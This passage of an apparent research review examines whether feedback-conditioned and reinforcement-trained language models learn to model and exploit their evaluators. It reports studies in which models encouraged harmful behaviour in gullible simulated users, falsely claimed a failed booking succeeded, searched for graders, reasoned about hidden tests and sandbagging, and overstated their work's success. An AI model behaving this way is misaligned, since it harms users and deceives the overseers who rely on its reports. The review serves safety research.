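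Accurate probes are not enough to show that a representation affects a model's output. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on tasks such as judging who wrote a text. The accuracy of probes on the text itself changed little, but in four of six model families, at least one judgment became harder to decode at the position where the model forms its answer. The models still held the information, but post-training had changed how they read it out. The experiments on quality scores and harm tags did not test whether altering the probed activations changed the output. Li and colleagues did run this test, but the models they steered had been trained without labels.

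None of these probes tests whether a model represents its evaluator's opinion separately from quality itself. Fan and colleagues trained their probes to predict the scorer's output, including any mistakes. As with the hurried rater, only pages the scorer got wrong could show whether a probe detects real quality or the scorer's opinion of it, and the study did not identify those pages. The model's accurate two-digit predictions are weak evidence that it had learned some of the scorer's quirks, since educational value is hardly that precise, but the same predictions could come from a single representation that blends quality with the scorer's opinion.

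Sam and colleagues' probes have the same limitation, with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. Li and colleagues used human judgments as the correct answers, but their probed models had no scorer to learn about. The question can't arise in the artificial grammars, because the labels record the coin tosses and are never wrong.

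## Whether conditioning on approval exploits the evaluator's mistakes

A model can exploit its evaluator's mistakes without representing the evaluator. Requesting approved answers changes how often the model gives each kind of answer, and errors the evaluator misses are less likely to be filtered out than errors it catches.

### How selection changes the errors

In the worked example, 40% of the answers that the hurried rater sees are wrong, and half of those errors sound confident. A model that had learned her labels perfectly and was conditioned on the "good" label would be wrong 21% of the time. But 86% of its errors would sound confident, because she approves confident errors six times as often as plain ones.

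Suppose developers then sample answers with the "good" label, ask her for fresh verdicts, train on the relabeled answers and repeat. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by her approval rate for it, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%:

| Rounds | Wrong answers | Confident errors (share of all answers) | Confident share of the errors | Her approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
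| 0 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 50% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 18.0% | 86% | 80.7% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 13.4% | 97% | 84.6% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 99.5% | 86.6% |

The answers get more accurate, and even confident errors slowly become rarer. But the share of errors that the evaluator tends to miss rises to nearly all of those remaining. Tone also starts to mislead readers who take confidence as a sign of accuracy. At the start, confident and plain answers are each correct 60% of the time. After one round, 92% of the plain answers are correct but only 70% of the confident ones.

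Selection helps here because the answers she likes best, the correct and confident ones, are good. It would eventually do harm if she liked some kind of wrong answer even more. Suppose that for every 30 correct, confident answers there is one wrong answer that cites an invented source, and that she approves 95% of the correct, confident answers and 99% of the ones with invented sources. Each round would multiply the ratio of invented-source answers to correct, confident ones by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so the invented-source answers would outnumber the others after 83 rounds.

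Bayes' rule limits how much one round of conditioning can raise an answer's probability. Conditioning multiplies that probability by p(good | y)/p(good), and the numerator can't exceed 1. With an approval rate of 66.5%, no answer can become more than 1.5 times as likely, so invented sources would rise from about 1% of answers to about 1.5%. A stricter label allows larger increases. In Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment, only about 5% of sentences got the "good" token, so a sentence that fooled the classifier could become up to 20 times as likely.

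None of this requires intent to deceive. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview, Emmons gives two conditions for a related problem, and neither involves intent. The human overestimates the behavior's reward by more than they overestimate the reward of the truly best behavior, and the behavior looks better to them than the best one does. The models in the table meet the first condition but not the second, because a model that was always correct, with the same mix of tones, would get 87.5% approval, more than any of them. A model that always invented sources would get 99% and meet both conditions.

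### The same optimum as reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning problem that the ideal feedback-conditional policy solves includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities, and the objective is to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer o by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales. In the proof by Luo and colleagues, the reward is the log probability of praise and β is 1. The exponential then cancels the logarithm, so the policy multiplies each starting probability by the probability of praise, just as the ideal feedback-conditional policy does.

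In the example, the starting model scores −0.65 on this objective, using natural logarithms, and the model conditioned on approval scores −0.41, which is the maximum. A model that gave only correct, confident answers would please the rater more but score −1.26, because it would never give the answers that make up the other 70% of the starting model's output.

Weakening the penalty has the same effect as adding rounds of relabeling. With β at 1/3, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probabilities by the cube of the approval rate, as three rounds of relabeling do. The 83 rounds that bring invented sources to the top correspond to a β of about 0.012. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty could therefore reach in one run the same policy that relabeling would reach only after many rounds.

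Luo and colleagues nevertheless present their method as avoiding the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Their evidence is that the method matched GRPO's accuracy, while GPT-5-nano, the evaluator, gave its answers lower scores than GRPO's later in training. This suggests that the method optimized less hard for the scores. But GRPO was just as accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that its higher scores came from hacking. GPT-5-nano also saw the reference answers, so it made few factual mistakes that either method could exploit.

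The equivalence counts against the broader claim. The probability of praise is a reward, so if an evaluator praises some bad answers, the ideal policy will favor those over bad answers that she criticizes. The method does have two protections, the penalty and the logarithm. The logarithm of a probability can't rise above zero, so no answer can get an enormous reward. Raising the chance of approval from 10% to 60% adds 1.8 to the reward, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds only 0.04.

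In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using its logarithm as the reward, or at least capping the reward. They are less sure that an explicit KL penalty matters much. They cite a finding that, at the same distance from the starting model, models trained with the penalty scored higher on an imperfect reward model but got no more true reward.

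The online stage of Luo and colleagues' method weakens the penalty, because each round starts from the previous model's answers and nothing ties the new model to the original. If the requested praise stayed the same and every round reached its optimum, the exponent on the probability of praise would grow by one each round. In practice, each round takes only a few training steps and the requested praise varies, so the exponent should grow more slowly. But the answers shrank as a result of praise for concision, which shows that such a loop can still escalate out of control.

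If the evaluator approved every correct answer and no wrong ones, the first round would remove every error and later rounds would change nothing.

### A high score or the highest score

Supporters of conditioning argued in late 2022 that it should exploit raters less than RLHF does. In their view, RLHF pushes a model toward the highest score it can get, even if that means exploiting human biases. The user of a label-conditioned model can instead request a high score that people regularly earn. The model then imitates the range of texts that got such a score, which should be less manipulative than the text with the highest score.

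Hubinger and colleagues see the same advantage in decision transformers, because the user can choose the exact level of reward. They compare this to a quantilizer, a proposed kind of agent that chooses at random from, say, the best 10% of its options instead of taking the best one. But they warn that a careless user could request a reward far above anything in the training data, which would make a decision transformer more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

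*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a milder failure. The achieved return followed the requested return up to about the best return in the data, then dropped sharply when the requested return was higher. An agent that fails this way performs poorly but does not exploit its scorer.

The supporters conceded that conditioning still exploits raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. The policies with the very highest scores are the problem, whichever method finds them. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* discusses training a decision transformer on its own attempts to improve performance with less extreme requests. It argues that such agents might keep the safety advantages of conditioning while catching up in ability. Each request can then be modest compared with the latest data,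 but the selection adds up over the rounds, as in the table, so the result may still be extreme.

Commenters on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022) debated whether filtering a model's outputs is safer than RLHF. Keeping only approved outputs gives the same distribution as a perfect label-conditioned model would, so most of their arguments also apply to conditioning.

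The commenter davidad argued that people tend to approve impressive-looking fabrications over "I don't know". In ordinary text, looking well reasoned usually goes with being coherent and consistent with other sources. On this account, reinforcement learning breaks that connection by optimizing the appearance directly, while filtering preserves it. Buck replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty only reweights the original distribution toward answers the overseer likes, and that this doesn't generally seem worse than picking the best of several samples. Which method does more damage at a given score depends on how the overseer's scores relate to the true value of the outputs.

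The example of the hurried rater also casts doubt on the idea that filtering preserves useful connections. Tone and accuracy were unrelated in the original answers, but among those left after filtering by her verdicts, confident answers were less likely to be accurate than plain ones.

Another commenter, LawrenceC, described a case where the methods differ greatly. A million normal sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence mistakenly receives a reward of 100,000. If developers keep only sentences with rewards above 99, the adversarial sentence is one of about 10,000 that remain. Under KL-regularized reinforcement learning, β would have to be about 7,200 to hold that sentence's probability to one half. With a penalty that strong, the best normal sentence would be only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training would have almost no useful effect.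 A reward with an upper limit, such as the log probability of praise, avoids this problem.

Sam Marks offered a toy model in which reinforcement learning makes outputs less truthful, while filtering makes them more so. One part of the model adds both truth and persuasiveness to an output, a second adds only truth and a third adds only persuasiveness. Suppose the parts have equal weights and equal random variation, and contribute 1, 1 and 2 points on average before weighting. The outputs then average 1 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. If a filter keeps outputs with a persuasiveness of 2, their truth score averages 1.17, because some of them are persuasive due to the first part, which also adds truth. Reinforcement learning that can change only the weights gives all the weight to the third part, which also raises average persuasiveness to 2 but lowers truth to 0.

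Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, replied that this model can't itself produce the filtered distribution, which filtering produces by generating many samples and discarding most of them. He argued that, with a KL penalty, the two methods can differ in this way only because of such limits on what a model can produce. Marks doubted that his example explains the failures people see in practice, since those failures also occur when developers pick the best of many samples.

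Christiano's reply matters for label-conditioned models because these models have to produce approved text directly, without discarding any outputs. They get the full benefit of filtering only if they can learn the distribution a filter would produce.

Some supporters also prefer conditioning because they think a conditioned model still only predicts text, so it may describe or imitate a deceptive character without having deceptive goals of its own. They argue that training for reward could give the model such goals. Critics reply that both methods produce outputs with predictable effects, and that it is unclear what the distinction changes in practice.

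Even if the model is only a predictor, users need to know what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues stress that users can condition such a model only on observations, not facts. In the example, the "good" label marks text that the rater approved, and no label marks text that is correct. The same rewards can also fit several predictions. If people reward images for beauty, a model might learn to predict beauty in general, the taste of these particular raters, or the work of a sycophant who wants their approval. Hubinger and colleagues add that fine-tuning a model on its own highly rated outputs is probably about the same as applying reinforcement learning directly. If so, the online methods above would lose much of their claimed advantage.

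### Approval that depends on luck

Conditioning has a related weakness even when the evaluator is unbiased. A good result may be due to luck, and a model trained on results will imitate the lucky attempts along with the skillful ones.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a gambling game that has three actions. The first always earns 1 point. The second earns 1 point half the time, but its losses bring its average to −2.5. The third is also a gamble and never earns exactly 1 point. If the recorded player chose at random, a third of the attempts that earned 1 point came from the second action. A model asked for 1 point therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the first action would have earned 1 point every time. More data doesn't help, because the model has correctly learned what the player did when earning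 1 point.

The problem also occurred in a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game that adds new tiles at random. A decision transformer succeeded in 57% of games at best, and training on 5 million frames worked no better than training on 5% of them. Paster and colleagues grouped similar attempts so that the groups did not depend on the game's random events, and labeled each attempt with its group's average return. With these labels, the success rate rose to 81%.

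In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive the general formula for an ideal return-conditioned model. The model multiplies the recorded player's probability of each action by the chance that the action leads to the requested return, then rescales the results to sum to one. The feedback-conditional policy has the same form, with praise in place of the return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove that return conditioning comes close to the requested return if the results of actions are nearly predictable and the requested return is common enough in the data.

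Two of their examples apply to evaluators. In the first, a safe action always earns a reward of 0.9, while a risky one earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a reward of 1 always takes the risk and averages 0.1. A rater could create the same situation by scoring careful answers 9 out of 10 and giving a 10 only to bluffs that succeed. Requesting a 9 would then work much better than requesting a 10, which supports requesting high but ordinary scores.

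In the second example, no request works well. A good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the rest. When asked for success, the model chooses each action half the time, so it succeeds in only 50% of attempts. Its choices still depend on how common each action is in the original data, which keeps rare exploits rare but also limits rare good behavior.

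The hurried rater approves a confident error when she doesn't check it. The 60% of confident errors that she approves become examples of approved text, and the model learns to repeat them. Developers could borrow the remedy from Paster and colleagues by collecting many verdicts on each kind of answer and using the average as the label. Confident errors would then be labeled 60%, and correct, confident answers 95%. An ideal model asked for 95% would make no errors.

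Averaging verdicts doesn't remove a blind spot, though. Answers with invented sources would be labeled 99%, and a user who requested that score would get only those answers. This would happen on the first such request, whereas a model conditioned on single verdicts would need 83 rounds before invented sources overtook the best honest answers.

### Models that learned which users to exploit

The strongest experimental evidence of a model exploiting particular evaluators comes from training that does not condition the model on feedback labels. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. Their method makes responses that received positive feedback more likely and those that received negative feedback less likely, then repeats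 the process with new conversations.

In one setting, users discussed personal problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning harmful responses could earn their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and give the others appropriate advice. It told the groups apart by the user descriptions in the prompt. In the main experiment, these descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target gameable users without that hint.

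The formula for conditioning may explain why such a small group can be enough. The ideal policy for a prompt depends on how the user who wrote it responds, not on how common such users are. If the prompt identifies the user and there is enough data, the responses of the other 98% do not prevent the model from learning to target that user. A label-conditioned model with the same information should therefore learn similar targeting, although Williams and colleagues did not test this. In preliminary experiments, they got similar results with a variant of expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own best outputs. That method is much closer to the rounds of selection in the worked example.

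In another setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then added GPT-4o-mini as a second evaluator to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to catch.

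Standard tests would have missed much of this. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

The targeting shows that the model's behavior depended on features of its evaluators. But the model could have learned to associate certain descriptions directly with certain responses, without representing the evaluators' verdicts separately from what was good for them. When the researchers let a model trained with 10% gameable users reason in a hidden scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Occasionally it planned to manipulate the user without claiming that this was good for them. Williams and colleagues caution that written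 reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge a particular answer, so it can exploit only mistakes that annotators in general make. A user's messages, however, can reveal that person's weaknesses.

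## Labels that name or describe the evaluator

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the prompt included descriptions of the simulated users, and the model learned from these which users it could exploit. Developers could deliberately supply such information by adding the evaluator's name to each feedback label or describing how the evaluator judges.

Suppose the hurried rater has a careful colleague who approves 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, regardless of tone. If each rater judges half the answers and the label is only "good", a perfect label-conditioned model will make confident errors in about 10% of its answers. If the label also names the rater, the model will make confident errors in 18% of its answers when a user requests the hurried rater's approval and in under 2% when a user requests her colleague's. The model has to learn how the two raters differ, because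 a single blended notion of "good text" can't produce both results. The raters differ mainly in how they treat confident errors.

A model trained on labels that name the evaluator could learn a separate set of habits for each name, without any general idea of what a rater is. Descriptions offer more than names because developers can describe an evaluator they don't have, such as one with unlimited time to check every fact. A model can respond sensibly to that description only if it has learned something that carries over from one evaluator to another.

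### Evaluation Conditioned Training

An online post, *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, turned this idea into a method. Developers attach a description of the evaluation to each training example and vary both the evaluation and its description. When they deploy the model, they give it a description of a better evaluator than any they could use in training.

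The first experiment used about 1,900 short news articles, each with one of four political slants from strong left to strong right. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to write these articles when asked for an unbiased one. The first copy was trained without labels, the second with labels that gave each article's slant as the evaluator's perspective, and the third with the same labels in random order. At test time, the second and third copies received a label for an "unbiased" evaluator, which had not appeared in training.

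Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the new articles for bias. The model with correct labels had an average bias score 53.9% lower than the model without labels and 41.8% lower than the model with shuffled labels. It beat the model without labels on 85% of the test topics and the model with shuffled labels on 60.5%. None of its articles failed a check for objectivity, compared with 27% for the model without labels and 23% for the model with shuffled labels.

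Before any fine-tuning, the model passed the objectivity check 97.5% of the time when it received the "unbiased" label. The labels may therefore have only preserved an ability that training on slanted articles otherwise damaged. The researchers accept this, and intended the slanted articles to represent cases where developers have nothing better to train on.

As with CTRL's codes, no one had judged these texts, which is a bigger problem for the question of evaluator modeling. The labels described an article's slant, and "unbiased" also describes text. One reader of the post objected that the experiment varied style, not the strength of the evaluator.

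The second experiment did vary the evaluator. A user claims an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model has to reply that the user is correct or incorrect. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO, using rewards from a simulated evaluator with a suggestibility of s:

| User's answer | Model's reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | s |
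| Right | "Correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The label was s as a percentage of its maximum, so the model saw labels from 33% to 100%. The test label was 0%, which describes an evaluator who gives no credit for agreeing with a wrong answer.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, reran both experiments with several random seeds. The political experiment now used an 8-billion-parameter model and pairs of prompts from opposite sides of an issue. Training examples with a progressive label had a strong answer to the progressive prompt and a weak answer to the conservative one, and the reverse held for conservative labels. The results, in percent, were as follows:

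| Model | Even-handed treatment of political prompts | Sycophancy on sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Trained without labels | 49.8 | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8 | 21.6 | 73.8 |

Sycophancy here means telling a user that a wrong sum is correct. For the original model, sycophancy and accuracy add to 100%, so the sycophancy figures appear to be shares of all answers. Since about half the sums were wrong, a rate of 47% would mean the model endorsed nearly every wrong one.

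Correct labels helped in both experiments, but the political model still did worse than the model it started from. Harris and colleagues caution that closely related Claude models wrote the political training data and graded the results, so the grader may have favored familiar writing.

The reward formula makes the sycophancy result less impressive than it looks. Endorsing a wrong sum earns a higher reward than correcting it only if s is above 1, which corresponds to a label of 67%. Half of the training labels were below that point, so the model had seen many evaluators who rewarded honesty and only had to behave the same way at lower labels. For the model without labels, s averaged 1, so endorsing and correcting a wrong sum earned the same reward on average. That model had no incentive to become more honest, and its sycophancy hardly changed.

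A model could earn the maximum reward with the rule "agree if the number is above 67, and otherwise check the sum". This rule depends on the evaluator's suggestibility but doesn't require the model to estimate the verdict internally. Still, the trained model replied differently to the same wrong sum depending on the label, which a single notion of a good reply can't explain.

The effect was also fragile. Six of the nine runs learned to use the labels well, while the other three remained sycophantic. According to the original post, the result depended heavily on details such as putting the label in bold, expressing suggestibility as a percentage and rewarding varied outputs early in training. In the rerun, the researchers chose which version of each model to keep partly by testing it at a suggestibility of 0.25, which is outside the training range, so the results on unseen labels were not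 fully independent of model selection.

In the first version of the experiment, sycophancy fell close to zero as the labels became stricter, then rose slightly as the labels neared 0%. The researchers were unsure why, but suggested that the model's learned behavior may weaken as labels move further from those in training.

### Whether a model would believe the description

A label that describes an ideal evaluator might not make a model answer as though that evaluator would judge it. In training, every description came with rewards from an evaluator that developers could build. A model that had learned what those evaluators were like could treat "an expert with unlimited time" as a flattering description of a hurried rater and continue to bluff.

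Harris and colleagues reply that a model can use a label to retrieve what it has learned about the real evaluation, or it can treat the label itself as a source of truth. They think it will do some of the second, because a label is useful whenever it reduces the model's uncertainty. If the model retrieves nothing about the evaluation, the label's description is even more useful. They remain uncertain and say that the problem deserves more attention.

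If a model disbelieved a label, that would itself be evidence that it models its evaluators. A model that had only learned to associate certain labels with certain replies would have no knowledge that could conflict with a new label. The objection therefore becomes more serious as models learn more about their real evaluators, and small models trained on simulated evaluators are a weak test of it.

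Prompting experiments show that models don't always weigh an answer by its source's stated reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions along with a predictor's answer and the predictor's stated accuracy. Both models shifted substantially toward that answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, the level of chance, or 0%, which should have ruled the answer out. They also shifted more at a stated accuracy of 1% than at 5%. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that attributing an answer to human experts affected how far models conformed to it, although the attribution was, by design, unrelated to whether the answer was right. Neither study trained models on the labels, so training with real consequences might improve how models use them.

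The reader who criticized the political experiment also proposed comparing meaningful labels with arbitrary ones, such as random identifiers. If random identifiers worked equally well for the evaluators in training, the model would not need the labels' meaning to learn how those evaluators differ. The authors welcomed the idea but did not include it in their rerun.

Inoculation prompting also changes the prompt to fit flawed feedback, but it describes the bad behavior instead of the evaluator, so it gives the model little reason to learn about who evaluates it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on code written to pass one visible test, with an added instruction to write code that passes that test and fails on other inputs. When later prompted without that instruction, the model cheated less than one trained on the same code with ordinary prompts.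 After training with two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems than before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. Developers must know the bad behavior in advance to use inoculation prompting, whereas Evaluation Conditioned Training requires them to know only how they evaluate. Harris adds that Evaluation Conditioned Training also doesn't require them to ask the model to misbehave. No one has compared the two methods directly.

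Inoculated models show that a label's wording can matter more than its meaning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it a Hitler persona, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did so when given the training instruction. Many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models inoculated while learning to write insecure code could misbehave when told that they write secure code. In later reinforcement learning experiments, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found misbehavior that depended partly on the format of the prompt. A label for a strict evaluator might similarly trigger behavior learned with labels for lenient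 ones, since the labels share most of their words.

### Tags that marked reliable sources

A label can also affect what a model learns from the text that follows it. Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using random strings as labels so that the model couldn't know in advance what they meant.

They gave famous people meaningless aliases. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", and served as a statement from one of two sources. The experiment had three steps:

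1. Train the model on definitions and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases. For one tag, the answers always fit the named person, so "xyz" was a queen. For the other tag, they never did.
2. Train the same model on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions.
3. Ask questions about the new aliases.

The model was Pythia 2.8B, and the data covered 4,000 people with six questions each. Over 20 runs with different tags, the model's answers fit the named person more often when the new definition had the reliable tag. The researchers describe the differences as small but significant. The second step contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for learning more from those definitions. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training changed how the model learned later. The effect first became noticeable in models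 with 1 billion parameters.

The researchers then made the tags less dependable. When a tag was unrelated to whether a definition was accurate, it had no effect on the model. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on inaccurate definitions with the reliable tag than on accurate ones with the unreliable tag. It had learned how reliable each source generally was and applied this even where the other training data contradicted it. A model trained on labels that name raters might similarly learn less from text that an unreliable rater approved, though no one has tested this.

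When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag, which doesn't fit the idea of trust. The researchers can't explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two training steps.

The model also didn't seem to look up a source's reliability when it answered. When the definitions put the tag before the alias, linear probes on the model's activations during test questions could not recover which tag had accompanied an alias. The probes succeeded when the alias came first, but the effect on learning occurred with either order. So a model can treat two sources differently without a decodable representation of the source when it answers.

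Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first concerns gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights. After the first step, the gradients for a definition and its matching questions were more similar when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning that definition would also improve the answers. The second is that the model stores definitions from the two sources slightly differently and learns to retrieve mainly the reliable ones. Neither explanation is established, and the data were artificial.

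Later work with more natural documents found weaker effects. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that supported false claims, and changing the credibility of the people and institutions in those documents had no clear effect on what the models came to believe. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) trained models on insecure code surrounded by warnings not to use it, and they reproduced such code about as often as models trained on it without warnings.

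These results don't necessarily conflict with implicit meta-learning. The random tags predicted which answers would appear elsewhere in the training data, so learning what the tags meant reduced the loss. The famous institutions and the warnings appear to have had no such connection. If that explains the difference, naming the evaluator will teach a model little unless the evaluator's reliability affects something else the model has to predict.

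### A name that selects truth or error

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give correct answers when "Alice" was in the prompt and systematically wrong ones when "Bob" was. In the addition task, the model read a sum and a name, then answered "True" or "False". Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 30 = 52 and rejects 12 + 30 = 42.

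Bob is in effect an evaluator with a blind spot, and the model learned to predict his verdict after reading the text. The researchers built 12 such tasks and fine-tuned eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each task, producing 96 models.

They then trained linear probes to predict the right answer from activations on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, whereas a probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would have repeated Bob's errors. When they trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best method still recovered 75% of the gap, scoring 0.79 where chance is 0.5. A probe trained to follow Bob scored 0.53 in that test, and one trained on the truth scored 0.87.

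Probes trained on Bob's answers didn't simply follow the model's output on Alice's prompts either. This suggests that probes could read both the truth and Bob's mistaken answer whichever name appeared in the prompt. But Bob's rules were simple, and features such as the presence of the word "not" may have been decodable before fine-tuning.

The researchers also trained a detector on the model's activations for Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's errors. Developers might use a similar detector to notice when a model's answers stop depending on what is true.

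Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the output. Varied phrasing hurt some methods. With Mistral 7B, one method that needs few labels recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt template but none of it with a mixture of templates. The best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) addresses the same problem by training a second persona within the model to reveal information the model holds, instead of reading the model's activations.

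The quirky models are stronger evidence for a distinct representation than the probes of quality and toxicity in label-conditioned models, because the researchers knew exactly where Bob was wrong. But these models also trained on Alice's correct answers to the same kinds of question. A model trained only on the hurried rater's labels would have to get its knowledge of the truth from pretraining or from the texts. The quirky models only judged statements, so the experiment did not test whether a model that can predict Bob's mistakes would use them to write false statements that he would approve.

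## What reinforcement learning teaches models about their graders

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the grader's score determines how training changes the model's weights, but it doesn't appear in the model's input as a feedback label. If models trained this way still form beliefs about their graders, labels can't be the only cause of such beliefs. A label-conditioned model that seems to know about its evaluator might then have learned about it some other way, especially if it also went through reinforcement learning.

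### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning used to train o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This part aimed only to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. They gave a range of tests to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and had another model read the checkpoints' reasoning.

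In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of its scenario. In one evaluation, a checkpoint from late in training was given an impossible coding task and considered whether hidden tests might detect its workaround for the requirements.

A narrower form of metagaming is remarking that a scenario looks like a test of the model's alignment. The share of samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although this training included no alignment tasks. It stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model was not making the remark everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

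Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives did matter. In another test, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased over training when it learned that a high score on a quiz would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform, but not when a low score would.

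Over the same period, the model considered more and more hypotheses about what a task rewarded, and it searched its environment for a grader more often. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare, so the model was evidently not learning this from repeated successful cheating. Its guesses could also be wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that a model may recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

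Later training, which included safety training, had very different effects on different tests. Between the late checkpoint and the released model, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples on the impossible coding task. On the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On log falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the log falsification result meant that the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

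Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, which put the model under pressure. In samples of recent traffic, the researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

### A critic's reading of the transcripts

One online critic read the published transcripts and objected to the concept itself. The critic argued that a language model receives only tokens, and that any capable model will infer where they came from and what their author wanted, so the line between a scenario and what lies outside it exists only in the experimenter's mind. The critic's favorite example was a transcript in which the model had to say whether the question it was answering was part of its developers' oversight. It is hard to see how a model could answer that without thinking about oversight.

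One of the researchers replied that they had chosen this transcript to show how tangled the reasoning can get and had never called metagaming harmful in itself. In clearer cases, the model reasons about monitors and rewards that the task doesn't mention. The researcher agreed that the concept is loose and needs a better definition.

The critic also distinguished reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. Some Claude models tend to make their work look more successful than it is. According to the critic, the model will readily agree that a particular user dislikes this, but getting it to stop is nearly impossible. A model trying to please that user, or even a gullible judge, should adapt, whereas a reflex would persist and wouldn't require the model to represent anyone's opinion.

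The critic accepts that models sometimes adapt to what they believe a grader wants, so the disagreement is mostly about how much everyday behavior this explains. Transcripts can't settle that, because the beliefs a model states may differ from the ones it acts on. A better test is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behavior changes.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

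*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, presents such a test. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so scoring well out of habit doesn't count.

Their method uses synthetic document fine-tuning and works as follows:

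1. Choose a behavior with two incompatible options. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop.
2. Describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as the users, prefers loops. Describe a second world in which the preferences are reversed.
3. Have a language model turn each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
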